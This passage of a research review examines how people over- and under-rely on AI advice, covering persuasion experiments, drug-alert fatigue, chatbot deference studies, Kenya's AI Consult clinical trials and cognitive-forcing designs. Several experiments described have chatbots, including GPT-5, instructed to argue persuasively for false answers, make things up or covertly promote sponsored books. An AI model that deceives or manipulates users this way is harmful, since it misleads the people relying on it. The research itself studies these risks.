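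Designers should not count on a model giving up. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had already removed the questions that caused the most trouble. A model that follows its instructions more closely may also defend a wrong answer more consistently.

### Human advisers in the same conversations

The fourth experiment can help show whether people were responding to conversation itself. Some of its 263 decision-makers, recruited online, talked to GPT-5, and others talked to another participant who had the same instructions as GPT-5 to argue for an assigned answer. All the decision-makers received feedback. Across all five questions, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human adviser's.

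Conversations with GPT-5 and with human advisers both averaged just under six messages, so the back-and-forth alone cannot explain GPT-5's advantage. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. When defending a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as a claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, while GPT-5 made false statements in about 5%.

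A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped people. On the last question, GPT-5 won 90% of disagreements if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that a person who turns out to be right but explains it badly gets little credit.

The human advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer (65% compared with 33%). GPT-5 was too, but by a smaller margin (78% compared with 63%) that fell just short of statistical significance. This difference between humans and GPT-5 could be due to chance, but if it is real, a more capable adviser can make a false answer almost as convincing as a true one.

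### How much comes from the instruction to persuade

Jones and colleagues told the model to argue as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up, so their figures do not show how often people would follow an ordinary assistant's unintended mistakes. They also offered no reward for accuracy, and conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute. People responsible for a patient or a drone might argue back for longer.

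In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect of the chat format separately from the effect of telling a chatbot to persuade. Participants chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which one book in five was secretly "sponsored". They chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when a search engine listed those books near the top, 26.8% when a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them.

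The instruction therefore added 34 points. The chat format added about four, which could be chance, though the data do not rule out an effect of up to about ten. Much of the conversation's success in Jones's third experiment may likewise have come from the instruction, but the analogy is loose because choosing between books is a matter of taste and nobody had to give up a right answer.

The loan experiment suggests the opposite. Its GPT-4 chatbot was meant to explain the AI's predictions, yet the people who used it had the lowest RSR of any group. A chatbot may persuade people without being told to if it only explains why the system reached its verdict.

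Unlike the conversation, the hint also allowed no replies and gave no reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) isolates the effect of allowing replies. British adults either discussed a political issue with a language model or read a 200-word persuasive message that the model had written. The conversation changed opinions 41% more than the message with one model and 52% more with another, differences of 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points. The message therefore achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect. If this result applies beyond political opinions, adding a paragraph of reasons to the hint would have closed a good part of the gap between 17% and 42%.

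### Why a hint is not a warning

A hint that names an answer is a bare recommendation. An alert would warn the student that something might be wrong with their answer, but leave them to find the problem. This difference nearly disappears in a two-choice question, because doubt about one answer suggests the other. A doctor who sees a drug alert, however, may have a dozen alternatives to choose from.

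The closest thing to a warning in these experiments was a "Sponsored" label. In a second experiment, Salvi and colleagues told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and put the label on those books. People still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, a fall of less than six percentage points that could be due to chance. So a plain warning did little to counter a persuasive conversation on the same screen. But the label gave people no reason to think the books were bad, so someone who liked the chatbot's suggestion could sensibly ignore it.

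None of the experiments tested how people respond when a system gives no alert, even though the absence of an alert is also information. Participants received advice on every case they were shown, and nobody had to notice that a case needed attention. In the example with 10,000 bursts of traffic, the drone operator gets 590 alerts, and five attacks trigger none. A dashboard or a chat could change how she handles the alerts, but it would not help with the five missed attacks unless she thought to ask about a burst that the software had not flagged.

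## What repeated use does to attention and checking

Most of the experiments so far tested people in a single session, but the drone operator uses her system for months. After that long, she may close the red banner within a second of seeing it, or accept the chatbot's verdicts without opening a log entry. This could be because she has seen the display too often to pay attention to it, has learned what to expect from the software, or follows a routine without thinking.

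### Four ways in which checking can fade

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The operator notices the banner less because she has seen it so often, and this could happen even if every alert were true. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, she stops glancing at the traffic because the software has rarely missed anything.

Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, takes the term from a model by Hoff and Bashir, who distinguish it from a person's general tendency to trust and from trust that depends on the situation. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. For example, an operator with a habit of dismissing alerts reaches for the "dismiss" button as soon as the banner appears, whatever she thinks of the software.

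These processes can contribute to one another. Learned trust can lead to complacency, and a dismissal that began as a reasoned choice can become a habit. Several of these processes could explain a rising dismissal rate, so researchers need more specific evidence to tell which are involved.

| Process | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls with each showing although the alerts are as accurate as before, and recovers after a break or when the alert looks different |
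| Complacency | The person looks at the raw data less as the system keeps being right, and misses failures that reasonable monitoring would have caught |
| Learned trust | The person's estimate of the system's accuracy follows its record and falls after errors they notice |
| Habit | The action continues in the familiar setting after the person knows that it no longer pays |

Suppose an operator has been dismissing alerts, and an update then makes most of them true. If she dismissed them because she had learned to distrust them, she should start acting on them once she sees the improvement for herself. If she can say that the alerts are usually right but still dismisses them, she is probably doing so out of habit. If she had started reading them again merely because the banner changed from red to blue, habituation would be the better explanation.

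Complacency is the hardest of the four to establish, because people can reasonably check a system less often when it is rarely wrong. A researcher has to show that they check less than the error rate justifies.

### How alerts teach dismissal and answers teach acceptance

In the example with 10,000 bursts of traffic, 495 of the 590 alerts were false. An operator who dismisses every alert is right 84% of the time and can return to work at once after each dismissal. About one in six runs of ten alerts contains no true alert (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17), so she could dismiss alerts for a long time before she had reason to regret it.

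Accepting the answers of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time usually works, and it finishes the task, while checking delays it. Some of the wrong answers will never be discovered, for instance if a user cuts off a harmless drone and nobody investigates. If the user finds out about only a quarter of the errors, the chatbot will appear to be right 95% of the time. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were not told the correct answers kept following an assistant that was always wrong.

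The habits of dismissing every alert and accepting every answer are hard to unlearn, because operators who don't check will not notice that the alerts have improved or that the answers have got worse.

### Overload and desensitisation among doctors

Doctors override most drug alerts, and many people blame "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two different explanations for it. In cognitive overload, doctors receive more information than they can sort through and miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. In desensitisation, which is essentially habituation, doctors respond less to an alert the more they are exposed to it. A clinic could treat overload by removing useless alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

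Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the acceptance rate for drug alerts could not fall much further.

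The results for reminders are consistent with overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference, so being busy does not explain the pattern.

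These figures compare clinicians with each other, so low acceptance could be a cause of frequent and repeated reminders rather than a result. If an ignored reminder comes back at the next visit, clinicians who accept few reminders will receive more of them, including more repeats.

To test whether clinicians became desensitised to reminders, Ancker and colleagues tracked six new ones month by month among 46 clinicians. If novelty mattered, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65 showed that pattern, and its decline could also be because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three showed no clear trend.

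Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians had already seen thousands of other reminders, so they may have been used to reminders in general before the first of the six arrived. Acceptance would then have started low and stayed there. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

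When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This pattern could reflect habit, but a doctor who has a good reason to override an alert usually has the same reason when it reappears. To find evidence of habit, researchers would have to look for cases in which the patient's condition had changed and the doctor still overrode the alert.

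Override rates can also fall without any change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they treated those alerts as before. To show that pharmacists were less fatigued, the hospital would need evidence of a change in how they handled the remaining alerts.

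### Security warnings that people stop seeing

Brain imaging provides more direct evidence of habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes work by Anderson and colleagues, who scanned people's brains as they saw the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre dropped by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. The drop was larger for security warnings than for ordinary software.

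Korka and colleagues also report the other signs of habituation. Attention recovers after a period without the warning, and polymorphic warnings, which keep changing their appearance, counter the decline. Learned distrust is unlikely to explain a response that weakens by the second showing, because one showing gives people almost no evidence of the warning's accuracy.

A weaker brain response does not necessarily change what people do. A driver can recognise a stop sign at a glance and still stop, and most people obey full-page browser warnings despite having seen them before. Repetition did change behaviour in a field experiment by Vance, Anderson and colleagues. People who repeatedly saw permission warnings while installing apps on their phones heeded them less over the weeks, and the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

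People's response to one warning can also carry over to another. Korka and colleagues describe a study by Egelman and colleagues in which people who recognised a warning they had seen on a website they trusted were less likely to read, and so to heed, a similar warning on a different site. If the drone operator's email program shows harmless red banners all day, she may pay less attention to the red banner that reports an attack.

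Changing an alert's appearance makes people look at it again but doesn't help them judge whether it is true. An operator who reads a redesigned banner carefully will find that it is still false about five times out of six, which is a good reason to ignore it. Polymorphic warnings are therefore most useful when the warnings are usually right but people have stopped noticing them.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers in one sitting

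The evidence on chatbots starts with much shorter exposure. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people each tried to solve seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

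Most participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The averages for people with the chatbot include puzzles on which they never opened the chat, which were nearly half of the total. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

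Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiment clearly shows that people followed wrong answers, but it is less clear how much they scrutinised them. Nobody recorded what people thought before they opened the chat, and the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that the puzzle suggests. Someone who had already settled on ten cents was keeping their own judgement when they agreed with the chatbot. However, the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the chatbot misled some people who would otherwise have been right.

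In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without bonuses or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were not just more suspicious of all its answers.

The same people got both the bonus and the feedback, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Together they also raised accuracy on a puzzle people did without the chatbot from 42% to 64%. People may have rejected more wrong answers because they were working harder on the puzzles, not because they had changed their minds about the chatbot.

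Deference within one session does not prove a habit. Shaw and Nave describe their results as a snapshot of a single set of exposures. Participants may have reasonably judged that a well-known chatbot would be good at puzzles. Some may have brought a habit from months of using ChatGPT, but the experiments cannot separate such a habit from that judgement.

The effect of bonuses and feedback suggests that people could still adjust, but these participants had both from the first puzzle, so they had no existing habit to break. To test this properly, researchers could give people an accurate assistant for several weeks, then make it much less accurate and tell them so. People who knowingly kept accepting the unreliable answers would be acting out of habit.

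### Changes over days, months and a year

Studies that follow people for longer have found changes in attitudes and use, but they provide little evidence about checking. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some people, the model drew on earlier conversations or on a survey they had filled in, while for the others it had no personal information.

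People's ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose with every session, by about 0.14 points a day. They also came to feel closer to it and said they were more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to these trends, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure.

People came to see the chatbot as more competent, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. This looks more like growing familiarity than a response to better advice. Relationship advice has no correct answers to check against, so there is no way to tell whether the extra trust was deserved. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and answering the same questions five times may have changed the ratings.

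Akbulut and colleagues tested overreliance only once, after the last session. The AI suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and people could accept or reject the suggestions. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. The researchers did not run the same test on the first day, so the experiment cannot show whether five days of use made people less critical.

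Talking to a chatbot every day does not necessarily lead people to keep using it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Among them, 14 chatbot users (22%) had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 game players (62%) who had kept playing the games.

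The chatbot was therefore no more habit-forming than the games by this measure. But people can keep doing something because they enjoy it rather than as an automatic response to a familiar situation. Replika also offers company more than advice, and an assistant that saves time at work might be harder to give up.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the third. The share who described the same sequence for solving problems (think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT, then work further on the result) rose from 3 of 21 to 9 of 23. This seems to show a routine forming that starts with the person's own thinking.

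Some of the participants were different each time, so part of the change may reflect who answered. The study also had no comparison group, and daily AI use was growing in many places.

Hümmer and colleagues argue that verifying the solution has become the hard part of solving problems with AI. In the third survey, fewer than half of participants (47.8%) solved the most complex of four mathematical problems. The share who believed ChatGPT's solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher, and fewer people thought they could prove it. But only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem answered the questions about belief and proof, while the accuracy figure covered submitted answers in general, so part of the gap may come from comparing different people. The comparison is also between easy and hard problems, so it is not evidence that months of use weakened anyone's ability to check.

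The longest of these studies, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), followed up with 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in 2024. During the experiment, some could use AI as usual, while researchers asked the others to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ reliably in dependence on AI or in problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life.

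Problematic AI use was low overall, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, tended to score higher a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for more of this link than how often people used it.

That last result needs some caution because Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. The original scale for problematic use also covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which overlaps with using it to manage feelings. And losing control over how much one uses a chatbot is a different problem from failing to check it, since someone could use one compulsively and still verify every answer.

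### What people learn when they stop checking

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes mathematically how a reliable assistant could lead people to check less, and what they would lose as a result. In the theory, people practice judging whether evidence supports a claim. An assistant gives its verdict, the person responds, and an independent source then explains the correct answer.

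One claim in the paper is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, because the trial studied the wrong people. Someone can give that response by copying the assistant's verdict without noticing the reason for it, whereas checking whether the trial studied the right people gives them practice with a rule that also applies to claims about reading apps or medicines.

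In the model, people start with what they have heard about the assistant's accuracy and revise it with experience:

Perceived accuracy = (k × stated accuracy + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (k + verdicts seen)

Here k is the number of verdicts that would carry as much weight with the person as the initial statement. The person is less likely to check when perceived accuracy is higher, unless the task requires checking. Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule, but that memory fades with time. Reading the explanation without having checked strengthens the memory much less.

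The first part of the model shows how the drone operator could become complacent. Suppose she has heard that her software is 80% accurate and treats this as if she had seen ten verdicts, eight of them correct. As before, acting on a wrong verdict costs $150, and a check costs $10 and finds 80% of errors, so a check is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $150 = $24 at first. After 15 correct verdicts in a row, her estimate of the software's accuracy rises to (8 + 15) ÷ 25 = 92%. A check now seems to be worth only 0.08 × 0.8 × $150 = $9.60, which is less than it costs, so she stops checking.

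If errors came at random, she would see 15 correct verdicts in a row only about 4% of the time. But if the software errs mainly when a drone installs an update, a few weeks without updates could easily produce such a run. She would then stop checking shortly before the errors returned. In Trattner's setting, she would learn of them from the explanation, but at work she might not find out, and her estimate would stay too high.

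The theory's least obvious prediction is that people who practise with an assistant they believe to be fallible will judge better on their own months later, even if the assistant never makes a mistake. Trattner simulated this with a test 90 days after practice.

| Practice with | Claims checked | Gain on the later test, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that is always right and described as such | 16% | – |
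| An assistant described as sometimes wrong that never errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| An assistant described as sometimes wrong that does err | 57% | 3.6 points |
| An assistant that is always right, with a task that requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

Trattner stresses that these figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how real people behave. The size of the gains depends heavily on how much people learn from an explanation when they have not checked. If they learn as much as they would from checking, the gains disappear.

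Experiments with people support some of the steps from perceived accuracy through checking to later judgement, but nobody has yet tested the whole chain. Trattner cites research in which people monitored automated aids less once the aids had proved reliable, and checked an aid more if they had seen it fail than if they had only heard that it could. He also describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted help from a chatbot or without one. When both groups later took an exam on their own, those who had used the chatbot scored lower.

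Doubt might make people check more thoroughly as well as more often, and this rival account would be hard to rule out. To test it, researchers could require everyone to check but tell only some of them that the assistant makes mistakes. Trattner's theory predicts no difference in what the two groups learn. But even when the simulations assumed that doubt made each check and explanation 50% more instructive, the typical difference was only half a point, so an experiment would have to be very large to detect it.

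### Checking without distrust

Trattner assumes that people check less when they think an assistant is more accurate. Pyae argues that checking can instead be routine, as when an editor proofreads the work of a writer they think well of. If so, people could come to trust an assistant more with use and still check it as much.

In a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day, about 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Respondents' answers to this question had almost no correlation with how much they trusted chatbots (r = .01). One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's response but always checked it.

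The survey cannot show that trust and checking are independent. It measured each with a single question, and most participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −.12, with a margin of error from −.28 to .04. People with more trust could therefore still check modestly less. Yazan and colleagues, who recorded people's browsing, did find that those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites.

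People may also check less than they say. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, never opened a source. The browsing records from Yazan and colleagues do give some support to the idea of a routine, because most participants either visited an ordinary website for every question or never visited one. Stable routines would produce this consistency, but so would lasting differences in how much effort people are willing to make.

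Both accounts could be right, since Pyae compares different people and Trattner describes changes within one person. An operator in the habit of opening the logs may check more than a colleague who trusts the software equally, but less than she did a year ago. To find out, researchers would have to record the same people's checks over several months while the system's accuracy changed. If checking is a routine, it should continue at about the same rate through a long run of correct answers.

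They would also have to record what people did during each check. An operator habituated to the logs could open the entries after every verdict, glance at the familiar columns and close them without comparing anything. She would still have the habit of checking, but it would not make her more likely to find an error.

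## Designs that combine alerts with explanation or prompt checking

An operator who glances at the logs out of routine might catch more errors if the alert showed which entry looked wrong, or if she had to judge the logs herself before seeing the software's output. Designers have tried both. The largest test of alerts with written reasons took place in clinics in Kenya.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year of supervised practice see most patients. As an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to the language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

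Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but can do so without changing the decision.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example of an alert with a written reason. An officer had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The model's message included the two abnormal blood values and a note that the diagnosis did not cover them, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia. With only a colour, the officer would have had to search the whole record for the problem.

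An alert that gives a reason can also prompt someone to collect new evidence. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking the heart because the baby's heart rate was high. Njeri listened to the heart, heard a whooshing sound and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

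### When to interrupt

In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, officers had to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. OpenAI attributes the low use to officers having to ask for help in the middle of a consultation. A tool that gives feedback only on request may also miss mistakes that users feel confident about, because people mostly ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure.

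The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically and reviews the notes each time the officer finishes one of five fields (the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines). Penda had first tried running the review when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

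Testing exposed other problems. If a red alert appeared while an officer was typing in the next field, acknowledging the alert counted as leaving that field. This started another review of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. An early version also had no green tick, so when no alert appeared, officers waited because they could not tell whether all was well or the model had not finished. Adding the tick resolved this uncertainty.

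Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history initially did too, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. Unlike the drone operator's banners, most red alerts are right, because mistakes are common enough in these visits.

### Fewer errors in the notes

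From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the colours it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

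After a month of getting used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Calculated from the published figures, the diagnostic error rate was about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and the treatment error rate was about 49% with it and 57% without it.

The doctors judged written notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped write it.

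Visits lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the silent group, so changes to the thresholds cannot explain the fall. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes. Officers could also have learned to write notes that did not trigger a red response. Switching the alerts off for a period and having doctors observe the care itself would help to show which they had learned.

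### Red alerts before and after coaching

In the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing officers the alerts made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

The officers had several reasons for not acting on the red alerts. The system was often slow, and the alerts did not always appear. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. According to OpenAI, others did not realise how important the alerts were.

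Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool and coach officers individually. It also showed each officer their own rate of unresolved alerts and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% in the silent group. The reductions in errors also became clear only in this period. In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower with the tool, but both differences could be due to chance.

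Coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show by how much, because Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable at about the same time and did not withhold coaching from a random group of users. Once officers knew that Penda was counting unresolved alerts, they also had a reason to edit their notes until the red alerts cleared.

The colours were related to the quality of care. The table shows how often doctors found an error in visits that ended with each colour, including visits in the silent group, where officers never saw the colours.

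| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

A third of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick still contained an error. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests, where the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green. An officer who took green to mean that nothing was wrong would be relying too much on the absence of an alert.

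### Better-rated care without fewer treatment failures

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

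The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance (p = .13). NPR's description of the result as a 23% decrease in failures is easy to misread because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

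The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had planned to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the care more highly when officers had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real benefit.

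The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics. Some officers in the comparison group may already have used AI Consult and learned from it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they must have followed at least some of it in most of the 716.

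This looks like widespread underreliance, even though the alerts interrupted officers and included reasons. Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice during the trial. The earlier 20% figure counts visits with an unresolved alert, not alerts that officers ignored, so we can't tell from the two studies whether officers became less responsive when the incentives ended.

### What the written reason adds

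Neither study shows how much the written reasons contributed, because officers got the colours, interruptions, reasons and suggested actions together or got none of them. The whole benefit could have come from a red window that made officers stop and reread their notes. Comparing the first version with the second does not isolate the effect of the reasons either, since both gave written feedback.

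A better test would show one group of officers only the colours, a second group the colours and reasons, and a third group the colours, reasons and suggested actions. If the reasons help officers judge the alerts, rather than just making the tool seem competent, officers who see them should follow more of the right alerts and fewer of the wrong ones than officers who see only the colours.

Such a trial would need many thousands of alerts to show whether the reasons made officers accept bad advice, because reviewers judged only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

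### Answering before seeing the advice

AI Consult comments on a diagnosis the officer has already written down, so the officer has to think about the patient first. Other designers make this step compulsory and call it cognitive forcing, a feature that interrupts a quick decision to make the user think more carefully.

In an early and influential test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases it missed the main source of carbohydrate, such as rice, which a person could often see.

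Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The results below combine these three forcing steps, which did not differ reliably from one another.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
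| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to replace, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

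Forcing steps did not raise accuracy across all meals. If they raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but by only one point overall, they must have lowered it by about five points on the rest. With these rough figures, a forcing step would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. It might still be worthwhile where catching the AI's errors matters more than average accuracy.

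According to the paper's abstract, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance, and people found both designs equally demanding. The pattern among individuals was clearer, with those who liked or trusted the system more tending to do worse when it was wrong.

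Having to answer first also seemed to protect physicians in the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, but it does not ensure that people read the explanation that follows. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, in which 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. Everyone gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then answered again.

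In one round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose a plainly wrong answer inside an explanation, and about 87% of participants missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before giving their final answer.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the AI and had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent about 54% as long on the advice when it matched their first answer as when it didn't. Answering first may therefore direct people's attention to disagreements, where they can most easily catch an error. It offers little protection when the person and the software are both wrong, as the drone operator and her software were about ten bursts in the earlier example.

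### Leaving part of the work to the user

A designer can also show the advice immediately but leave part of the reasoning for the user to finish. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested such partial explanations. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

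Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so making people do more of the work was not an advantage in itself. In both tasks, people could check an explanation directly, for instance by adding up the lengths along a route. The cost-benefit account predicts that full explanations should help in such tasks. A partial explanation might work better when a full one is persuasive but hard to check, though these experiments did not test this. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from explanations than others did.

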